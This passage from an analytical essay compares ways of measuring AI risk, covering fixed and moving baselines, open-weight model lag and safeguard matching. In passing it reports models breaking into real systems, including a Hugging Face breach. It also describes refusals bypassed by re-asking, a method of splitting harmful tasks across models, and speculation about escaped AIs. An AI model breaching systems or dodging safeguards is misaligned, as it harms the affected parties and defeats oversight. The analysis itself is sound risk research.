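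Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that allows comparison between companies and also captures how risk accumulates across all of them. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, a category for cases where experts agree on what to do but practice lags behind. That seems too optimistic, because the Forum, whose members would have to implement the measure, calls the choice of baseline an open question, and its members' policies use different baselines.

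Neither source offers evidence that creep has already made a catastrophe more likely. The 10% steps in the table are invented, and real models might add no risk for several generations and then a lot at once. A large jump would be easier to catch, because it would also exceed a limit measured against the moving baseline.

### How fast open-weight models catch up

Several companies include open-weight models in their baseline, so the baseline moves whenever a better open-weight model comes out. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the latest date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. It was six months on a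 stricter test, which required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older model's.

More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo at 177 days behind.

For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. By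 October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months before. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag did not necessarily grow between July and October.

These figures give a rough idea of how long a capability counts as new. Suppose a closed model is the first to offer some dangerous kind of help, on 1 January. An open-weight model would offer the same help in early April if the lag is 93 days, at the start of May if it is four months, and at the start of August if it is seven months. From then on, a developer that includes open-weight models in its baseline can report that such help from its own model adds little or nothing. A company that reviews its models every six months could find that a capability was new at one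 review and part of the baseline at the next. If the baseline also includes rivals' closed models, the capability stops being new the day the first model comes out.

Whether a model passes can depend on exactly how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose the closed generations in the table arrive every four months and the regulator uses the best open-weight model as its baseline. If the lag is four months, the baseline always matches the previous closed generation, so every new model has a ratio of 1.1 and passes. If the lag is six months, the baseline on release day is two generations behind, so every model after the first has a ratio of 1.21 and exceeds the limit of 1.2. Epoch's two estimates of the lag, made for the same period from the same data, are four and six months.

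The true lag may be longer than either. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, where their developers can't have practised on the questions, and because closed developers don't always release their best models. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that some companies that host open-weight models run them badly, which would lower the models' scores on private tests and make the gap look larger than it is.

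The lag could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months for Chinese models, many of which have open weights, as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs. If this journalist's projection is right, a moving baseline would become stricter for closed models, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

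### Equal scores and unequal risk

All these lags are based on test scores, but two models with the same score can create very different risks. The clearest reason is safeguards, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or fix every copy. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

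The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. It seemed harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

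A cheaper attack may also attract more attempts. At developers' advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open-weight model could therefore create more risk than a closed model with the same score. In that case, the closed model's developer would be wrong to assume that the world already contained that much risk before the open-weight model was released.

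The opposite error is also possible. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled, and a real attack that stalls there might do no damage. A good general score is weak evidence of skill at any one dangerous task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, did significantly worse than the newest closed models at cyberattacks. AISI also warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other capabilities, so a developer could not use them to claim that dangerous help with biology is already available.

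A model far behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, which Epoch had placed six to seven months behind the frontier. The model studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

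That result raises a problem for the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which would match precautions to a model's distance from the closed frontier. Models beyond the frontier would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. As the frontier advances, increasingly dangerous models qualify for these lighter requirements. If open-weight models stayed two generations behind in the table, the eighth generation would be released after only simplified evaluation as soon as closed developers had the tenth, even though the eighth would more than double the original risk. The framework accepts, however, that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm a model will do later.

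### When the risk falls

A model can also drop back below a limit without changing, if society's defenses improve. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers consider society's resilience when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

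Suppose that, after the eighth generation, better defences halve the chance that any attack succeeds, with or without AI. The risk without AI falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the risk with the eighth generation falls from 2.14% to 1.07%. That is within a total limit of 2%, and the added risk, now 0.57 points, is within the limit of 1 point. But the ratio is still 2.14, because the defences have reduced both numbers equally. The three limits, which had all stopped the same model, now disagree:

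| Limit | First generation over the limit before defences improve | First generation over the limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Added risk of 1 point | 8 | 12 |
| Total risk of 2% | 8 | 15 |

The added risk here is measured against a baseline that holds only the AI fixed, so better defences lower the baseline too. Defences that work equally well against every attacker therefore don't help developers meet a ratio limit, but defences aimed at attacks that use AI do. If defenders removed three quarters of the 1.14 points that the eighth generation adds, without affecting other attacks, the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

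It is reasonable to let developers release a model once the world can cope with it. But if they then release models up to the limit, they use up the whole improvement. Under the total limit, the fourteenth generation would be legal and would bring the yearly risk back up to 1.9%, almost where it was with the seventh. A government that had paid for the defences might prefer to keep some of the benefit by lowering the limit. Defences could also lapse, for instance if an agency loses its funding. A developer could then restrict a closed model again, but an open-weight model released because of those defences would stay in circulation.

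A moving baseline can also fall because companies sometimes withdraw closed models. If the developer of the seventh-generation model withdrew it after the eighth came out, the eighth would have to be compared with the sixth. Its added risk would then be 0.37 points instead of 0.19, above the limit of 0.25. A regulator that checked only at release would miss the change.

### Reporting against both baselines

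The Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safety standards as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This might stop safeguards from weakening, but it would not stop risk creep, because a filter that blocks 90% of dangerous attempts leaves five times as much risk on a model that is five times as dangerous without the filter.

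The more obvious solution is to report against both a fixed and a moving baseline, as with Hazard B. The eighth generation's figures would be 1.14 points against the fixed baseline and 0.19 against the moving one, so readers could see that the risk had already risen by 0.95 points before this model.

Reporting both figures would perhaps take only a little more work than reporting one. Williams and colleagues say that risk relative to a baseline is generally easier to measure than total risk, and it is easiest when the baseline is a model that researchers can test today. Risk in a world without AI is harder to estimate, but it is the same for every company, so a public body could make one estimate for each hazard and update it as defences change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a check that auditors could use on such estimates. The researchers falsified three of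 twelve probability estimates, along with the reasoning behind them, and then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. An expert who approves the false estimates is probably not checking the others very carefully.

The eighth generation passes one limit and fails the other, so the regulator still needs a rule for deciding whether it may be released. If a model must stay within both limits on added risk, the regulator stops the sequence at the eighth generation, as it would with the fixed baseline alone. If a model needs to stay within only one, the regulator stops the sequence at the eleventh. Under this more lenient rule, the regulator would never stop the sequence if it used the two ratio limits instead. Choosing the rule means facing the original choice of baseline again, although the public could at least see what each choice permits.

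Reporting both numbers also doesn't settle who should reduce the risk. Blocking the eighth generation would keep the yearly risk at 1.95%, avoiding an increase of 0.19 points. To remove any of the other 0.95 points, a regulator would have to restrict models already in use or pay for better defences.

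## Whether matching a rival's weaker safeguards raises total risk

In the example of two similar models, the second added only 0.05 percentage points of risk because most attackers needed only one model. That figure assumes that the first model is equally dangerous and that attackers can easily find and use it. Williams and colleagues divide the argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards into three steps. A developer must show that the rival's model has crossed the same capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. They find serious difficulties at every step, and no company policy explains how the company would carry out these steps.

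### What a developer knows about its rival

Companies find it hard to judge their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Judging a rival's model is harder, because a developer may have only the rival's public claims, which can be exaggerated or based on different tests.

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This rule is cautious for a company's own models but can be reckless when applied to a rival's, because a mere suspicion that the rival's model was dangerous could then justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI. The framework's marginal-risk clause instead requires rigorous confirmation, but does not define what would count.

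A common measure of capability would help. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared safety standards. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company would base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

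Developers can also underestimate a rival's safeguards. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a model learns only that the model did not refuse. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards also include monitoring that catches malicious users before they do too much harm, and limiting access to trusted people. The tester might see no sign of the monitoring, and companies keep some safeguards confidential. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards, and may be biased towards thinking their own are better than a competitor's.

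According to InfoCom, OpenAI described its recent pause in training its most capable models as a safety decision made without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. A company without that knowledge would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards were weaker, unless the rival's model was open-weight and the company could test it for itself.

Mistakes at these steps can lead a developer to add much more risk than it expects. In the two-model example, an unfiltered second model adds 0.05 points if the first is equally dangerous, but 0.4 points if the first adds no risk. A developer that is 80% sure its rival's model is equally dangerous should therefore expect to add 0.12 points, above the limit of 0.1. It would have to be about 86% sure to stay within the limit.

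### Attackers with a choice of models

Suppose the developer is right about its rival, and the two models are equally capable. According to Williams and colleagues, lowering the developer's safeguards would leave the total misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Attackers may not know which model will help them. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Forty know that the rival's model will provide it, and the other 60 try only the best-known chatbot, which refuses. If the chatbot's developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, all 100 get help. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, but attackers could learn about both models from the announcement. A secret change would still be worse, because nobody outside the company could challenge it.

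Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases. But moving from a closed model to an open one can require suitable hardware and some technical skill, and an attacker may already be using the closed model. Switching can save money, since the open-weight models in AISI's simulated attack were cheaper to run. The condition therefore probably holds for professional cybercriminals. It is more doubtful for novices, the main concern of several companies' thresholds for biological weapons.

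The third condition is the least likely to hold. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can divide a harmful task between two models, giving the difficult parts that look harmless to a capable model with good safeguards and the easy parts that are openly malicious to a weaker model with poor safeguards. In the paper's experiments, combinations of models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. No similar test appears to have used current models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

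Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the better-protected model loses its safeguards, and their result could support either side. If attackers can already get the harmless-looking parts of a task from the protected model, its refusals prevent less harm than they seem to, so removing them adds less risk. But two unprotected models with different strengths would let an attacker choose the better one for every part, including the openly malicious ones. Having that choice probably matters more when the malicious parts are difficult, because a weak model cannot do them.

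A second weakly protected model also gives attackers a backup. If the rival later improves its safeguards or bans the attackers, they can continue with the other model, whose developer matched the rival's old safeguards.

### Accidents and the number of users

Some harms depend mainly on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and "AI psychosis", a term for mental-health problems associated with chatbot use. If one chatbot gives someone dangerous advice about a medicine, the users of other chatbots are no safer as a result.

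Suppose a model with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, and a model with strong safeguards harms one in ten million. A rival with weak safeguards and 100 million users harms 100 people a year, while a developer with strong safeguards and 500 million users harms 50. If the developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it harms 500, and the yearly total rises from 150 to 600.

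The developer might reply that its strict safeguards annoy people, who then switch to the more dangerous product. If 50 million switched, the total would be 195, still less than a third of 600. In this example, matching the rival avoids increasing harm only if all the developer's users would otherwise have left.

This is a strong objection to matching in general, but it has little force against OpenAI's clause. The clause covers only severe harms in the areas the company's Preparedness Framework tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The main concern with self-improvement is loss of control.

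### Several chances to lose control

An AI system can escape human control without an attacker choosing it, so the three conditions for misuse do not apply. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the probability.

If each of *n* models has a probability *p* of escaping, and the escapes are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where (1 − *p*)^*n* is the probability that none escapes. With *p* = 1%, this probability is 1% for one model, 1.99% for two and 4.90% for five.

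Independence means that learning of one model's escape would not change the estimated risk that the others escape. That is unlikely when developers use similar methods. The table compares independence with a case where half of each model's risk comes from a flaw that all the models share, and a case where either all the models escape or none do.

| Models with a 1% chance of escape | Independent | Half the risk from a shared flaw | All escape or none do |
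|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 4.90% | 2.98% | 1.00% |

Correlation reduces the probability that at least one model escapes, so each extra model seems to add less risk. But it does not change the expected number of escapes, which for five models is 0.05 in every column. The 1% in the last column is the chance that all five models escape at the same time, which could be much harder to contain than one escape.

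The table also leaves out any interaction between escaped systems. Williams and colleagues suggest that these systems might exchange code and strategies or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour. This is speculative, but such interaction could make a disaster both more likely and more severe than the formula implies.

A developer deciding whether to match a rival's weaker safeguards should consider how much risk its own change would add. Suppose its model has a 0.1% chance of escape and the rival's has a 1% chance. If the escapes are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is 1.10%, and matching the rival would raise it to 1.99%. That increase of 0.89 percentage points is almost as large as the 0.9 points the change would add if the rival did not exist. Matching would leave the total unchanged only if the two models would always escape together.

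Incidents in 2026 suggest that AI companies' safety failures are somewhat correlated, but far from perfectly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI disclosed its model's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. The companies had similar failures, but one company's breach did not prevent or replace the other's.

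### When the harm would probably happen anyway

The argument for matching can seem most persuasive when disaster looks almost certain. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence, an AI capable enough to kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of making its system safe by then. They are equally likely to build one first, and the first system decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous successors and an unsafe one would kill everyone.

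The probability that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. In 90% of those cases the first system is unsafe, so the risk of extinction is 89.3%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, and with one, 72%. Each of the three can therefore truthfully report that it adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk from the other two. The three reported increases add up to less than a tenth of the total risk.

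Most of the added risk comes from whichever developer is counted first. The first adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.9. Averaging over every possible order gives each developer 29.8 points, and these shares sum to the total.

The 2.9-point figure correctly measures how much the risk would fall if one developer quit and the others carried on, but it doesn't measure the value of that developer's safeguards. If the developer stayed in the race and raised its chance of making its system safe from 10% to 50%, the risk of extinction would fall by 13.2 points, because the developer would finish first about a third of the time. Lowering its safeguards to its rivals' level would add those 13.2 points back. A developer can therefore add much more risk by weakening its safeguards than by taking part.

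This result assumes that the first superintelligence alone determines the outcome. If any unsafe superintelligence could cause extinction, whether or not it came first, the total risk with three careless developers would be 97.8%. One developer's improvement from 10% to 50% would then reduce it by only 2.5 points. Matching a rival's weaker safeguards would therefore add little risk, but only because the other two developers would already make the total risk very high.

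Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when more causes are present than are needed to produce it. The worker's disease in the asbestos example was overdetermined because exposure at two of the five mines was enough to cause it. At least four of the mines would have had to protect him to prevent the disease. The "but for" test that Koessler and colleagues borrow from the law would hold none of the mines responsible, because he would still have become ill if only one of them had protected him.

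Courts do not always apply that test, and Williams and colleagues think an AI company could be especially vulnerable legally if it had recognised a danger and installed safeguards, then weakened them because a rival had none. It would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They do not give a full legal analysis, but the moral point does not depend on one. If several developers could have prevented a harm together, the small effect of each acting alone does not excuse them all.

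### How one developer can lower everyone's safeguards

All these calculations assume that rivals' behaviour is fixed, but a developer that lowers its safeguards also gives its rivals a reason to lower theirs. Williams and colleagues warn that if companies use competitors as their baseline, the least responsible one can set the standard for the industry. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a company that cuts safety testing can release sooner and improve its market position, so the others cut theirs to keep up. They end up in much the same positions as before, with less safety than any of them wanted.

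*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to keep. A developer that can't see what its rival has built may therefore struggle both to justify weaker safeguards and to trust an agreement to keep strong ones.

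Companies also face pressure to keep their safeguards strong. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early precautions can prepare a company for future regulation. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its pause in training hurt it competitively, and that Anthropic delayed initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. These decisions show that companies don't always choose speed, though both came during a year of intense public concern about AI safety.

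OpenAI's marginal-risk clause drew criticism soon after it was published (Fortune, 2025). The clause is meant to prevent a race to the bottom by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but it does not specify by how much. In the earlier budget for biological risk, five developers each stopped 90% of dangerous attempts, and the total risk was 40 in 100,000 a year. If one of them stops only 50%, the total rises to 72. If the other four also drop to 50%, the total is 200, and if they stay slightly more protective and stop 51%, it is 197.

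Another condition in the clause should prevent this. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and each of the four developers in this example would add 31 in 100,000. The condition protects much less when the risks overlap, because each developer's increase then looks small but the increases can accumulate.

The requirement to stay ahead stops two developers from undercutting each other, provided both follow it and know each other's safeguards. If one stops 90% of attempts and the other 80%, the first may drop to 81%, but the second then has no weaker rival to match. The decline can restart if they misjudge each other. If each underestimates the other by ten points and stays one point above its estimate, the first drops to 71%, the second to 62%, and the first again to 53%. OpenAI's promise to share information about its safeguards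 may therefore help more than the promise to stay slightly ahead, because better information would correct the estimates.

Neither promise binds a rival that has made no such commitment. If the rival has gained customers by stopping only 50% of attempts, and loses that advantage when the others drop to 51%, it can drop to 30%. The others could then drop to 31% and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than the rival.

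## How the three measures behave under uncertainty

Most of the examples so far assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Real estimates of the worst risks can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and this disagreement affects total risk, added risk and the risk ratio differently. The ratio is the easiest of the three to estimate for some hazards but useless for others.

### Two invented hazards

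Suppose experts think the yearly risk of a familiar kind of attack is between 0.001% and 0.1%, and that a new model would multiply it by 2 to 4. They know the ratio to within a factor of 2. But their estimates of the added risk differ by a factor of 300, from 0.001 percentage points if the model doubles the lowest baseline to 0.3 points if it quadruples the highest.

Suppose a model creates a hazard that barely existed before. Experts put the baseline risk between zero and one in ten million a year, and agree that the risk with the model is one in 100,000 a year. The added risk then varies by only 1% across that range of baselines. The ratio is at least 100 and grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero.

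The table applies the three limits from the first set of examples.

| | Familiar attack | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0 to 0.00001% |
| Total risk (limit 0.5%) | 0.002% to 0.4%: within | 0.001%: within |
| Added risk (limit 0.1 points) | 0.001 to 0.3 points: unclear | about 0.001 points: within |
| Risk ratio (limit 2) | 2 to 4: at the limit or over | 100 or more: over |

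Uncertainty prevents a decision only when the range of estimates includes the limit. The total risk of the familiar attack is uncertain by a factor of 200, but every value in the range is within the limit. The new hazard's ratio has no upper bound, but it is certainly above the limit of 2. Only the estimates of added risk from the familiar attack fall on both sides of the limit, which leaves the regulator unsure what to do.

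A clear verdict can still be a bad one, as it was for Hazard A. Here, the model that fails the ratio limit adds only 1% of the risk that the added-risk limit allows.

Large attacks on electricity grids may be a real example of a baseline near zero. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the American grid. He considers a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. History can give an upper bound for the risk of such an event but no lower bound. Twenty years without one would be statistically compatible with any constant yearly risk from zero to about 14%. An analyst who wanted a ratio would have to get the baseline from another source, probably expert judgement.

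### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Experiments can reduce some of this uncertainty, but even a large one may leave a wide range of plausible estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 and involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience.

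The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks with harmless materials, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

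The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval from about −10 to +7 points.

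Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 2 on the ratio of success rates and a limit of 5 points on the difference:

| | Ratio (limit 2) | Difference (limit 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | 0.79: within | −1.4 points: within |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.62: over | about 7 points: over |

The choice between the observed result and the upper end of the interval matters more here than the choice between ratio and difference. With so few successes, a single result can noticeably change both measures. If one success had occurred in the AI group instead of the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23 and the difference +1.2 points.

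Turning the difference in success rates into added yearly risk would also require an estimate of how often people attempt such attacks, which the trial does not provide.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

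The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

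The figure of 1.42 is for one task, and an attack requires several. An AI model that multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. The trial does not show this compounding. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The choice of task also limits how high a ratio can go. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference of 13.5 points but a ratio of 1.25. Even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.8. A model therefore cannot reach a limit of 2 on any task that more than half of the control group can do.

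These results do not settle how much risk the models of 2026 pose. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, errors that better models could avoid. The participants were also not expert users of AI. They had four hours of training in using it, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

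Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The trial also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did with the tasks tested. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models do not have a very large effect on beginners doing this work, but weak evidence about anything else.

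### What cybercrime costs

Published estimates of cybercrime's yearly cost range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, even though its baseline should be easier to estimate because there are millions of cases to count. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 of these estimates and put the cost at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This total includes about $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses and other organisations, and $100 billion in other spending on defence. It leaves out harms such as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

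The calculation behind the business figure shows where the uncertainty comes from. A British government survey asked firms how much their single worst incident of the year had cost. Lukosiute and colleagues averaged this over all firms, including those that lost nothing, and got about $726 per firm. They then multiplied that average by 3 to cover other incidents, by the number of British firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by about 32 to scale from Britain to the world.

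The multiplier of 3 is an acknowledged guess. Firms that suffered attacks averaged about 20 a year. With the same inputs, the world total would be about $60 billion if only each firm's worst attack cost anything, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much as the worst.

The figure for individuals depends on a similar choice. Lukosiute and colleagues take it from an American survey of six kinds of cybercrime and scale it up to cover the rest. They divide by 30%, those six kinds' share of cases against individuals in 2019, although they report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Dividing by 14% would raise the estimate from about $200 billion to about $440 billion. The total would still be inside their interval, which suggests they were right to make it so wide.

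Several companies have used dollar figures to define severe harm, and the uncertain baseline affects a high limit much more than a low one:

| Yearly cost of cybercrime without the new model | Damage added by a 20% increase | Increase that adds $100 billion | Increase that adds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 100% | 1% |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | 20% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | 10% | 0.1% |

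A limit of $100 billion in added damage could therefore correspond to a ratio limit anywhere from 1.1 to 2. A developer that knew its model would increase cybercrime by exactly 20% still could not tell whether it was over the limit. With a limit of $1 billion, the same developer would be far over at every baseline in the interval, and better data on cybercrime would not change the decision.

The definition of the harm may matter more than either number. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that companies' safety policies typically concern single large events, whereas cybercrime consists of many small ones. Even the notorious WannaCry worm cost at most about $10 billion. If a $100 billion limit applies to each event separately, a model could add $100 billion in damage through thousands of thefts and frauds without exceeding the limit.

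People might not notice the increase afterwards either. Lukosiute and colleagues think the data are too poor to reveal a gradual rise caused by AI. They suggest tracking other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software and changes in whom fraud gangs recruit. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had increased damage from a given type of crime by, for example, 20%. The panel could apply this ratio limit without agreeing on the total cost of cybercrime, but it would still need the total to decide which types of crime deserved the most attention.

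### When errors cancel

Williams and colleagues claim that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. This holds when the same error affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose a survey picks up only half of all cybercrime losses every year. If true losses rise from $500 billion to $600 billion, the survey shows a rise from $250 billion to $300 billion. It shows the correct 20% increase but only half of the added losses.

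If victims become more willing to report their losses, even the percentage is wrong. For example, if the survey picked up 55% of losses in the later year, it would show $330 billion, an apparent rise of 32%.

The kind of error determines which comparison survives. In the next table, the true risk is 1% without a model and 1.5% with it.

| Error | Estimated baseline | Estimated risk with the model | Added risk (true value 0.5 points) | Risk ratio (true value 1.5) |
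|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates twice too high | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 |
| Both estimates 1 point too high | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.25 |
| Only the baseline twice too high | 2% | 1.5% | −0.5 points | 0.75 |

An error that multiplies both risks by the same factor leaves their ratio correct, and an error that adds the same amount to both leaves their difference correct. An error in only one of the risks makes both measures wrong. In the last row, such an error makes a dangerous model look beneficial, even though the estimate of total risk, 1.5%, is correct.

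Errors in estimates of misuse risk often multiply, because an attack has to succeed at several steps in turn. Koessler and colleagues mention five for a biological attack, from the idea to the release. If an analyst is wrong by a factor of 2 in the same direction at all five steps, the estimated risk is wrong by a factor of 32. But if a model changes the chance of success at only one step, the other four cancel out of the ratio. If the analyst can estimate that change to within a factor of 2, the ratio is also wrong by at most a factor of 2. Errors at the other four steps still affect the estimate of added risk.

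This is the strongest argument that comparisons are easier, but it supports ratios much more than differences, and marginal risk usually means a difference.

Random errors can make the difference between two risk estimates less certain than either estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates that the risk is 2% at baseline and 2.4% with the model, each with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.7 points. In general, if each estimate has a standard error *s* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the standard error of the difference is *s*√(2(1 − *ρ*)). The difference is more certain than the individual estimates only if *ρ* is above 0.5.

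In a good experiment, many errors affect both groups. Hong and colleagues used the same laboratory, tasks and assessors for everyone, so an unusually hard task would lower success in both groups. But poor use of AI could lower success only in the AI group. If real attackers get more out of the models than the participants did, the trial underestimates both the difference and the ratio.

Comparisons between AI and human experts have more errors that affect only one side. If a test gives the experts too little time, for example, their scores fall and the model looks better by comparison. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies of human performance used to judge AI models and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous enough to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance. Comparisons with a rival's model have a similar weakness, because a developer knows much more about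 its own safeguards than about the rival's.

An organisation may be able to compare two systems without estimating the risk of either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this when an organisation wants to replace an existing process with AI and nobody knows the correct answers. In the paper's example, two people score each funding application, and the organisation is considering replacing one of these people with a language model. It would compare how consistent the systems are when they see the same application again or reworded, how they perform on standard tests, and how they do against each other in structured games.

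Their assumptions are hard to meet. The systems must be independent, because a model trained on another's output may agree with it for that reason alone. The evaluators must also accept that the existing process is tolerably safe. That may be reasonable for an office that has scored applications for years, but it is often disputed when the baseline is a rival's poorly protected model.

These tests also measure signs of risk more than risk itself. For example, a model that approved every fraudulent application would be perfectly consistent. The framework could help a team find where two systems disagree, but a regulator would still need evidence about which one was right.

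### Central estimates and upper bounds

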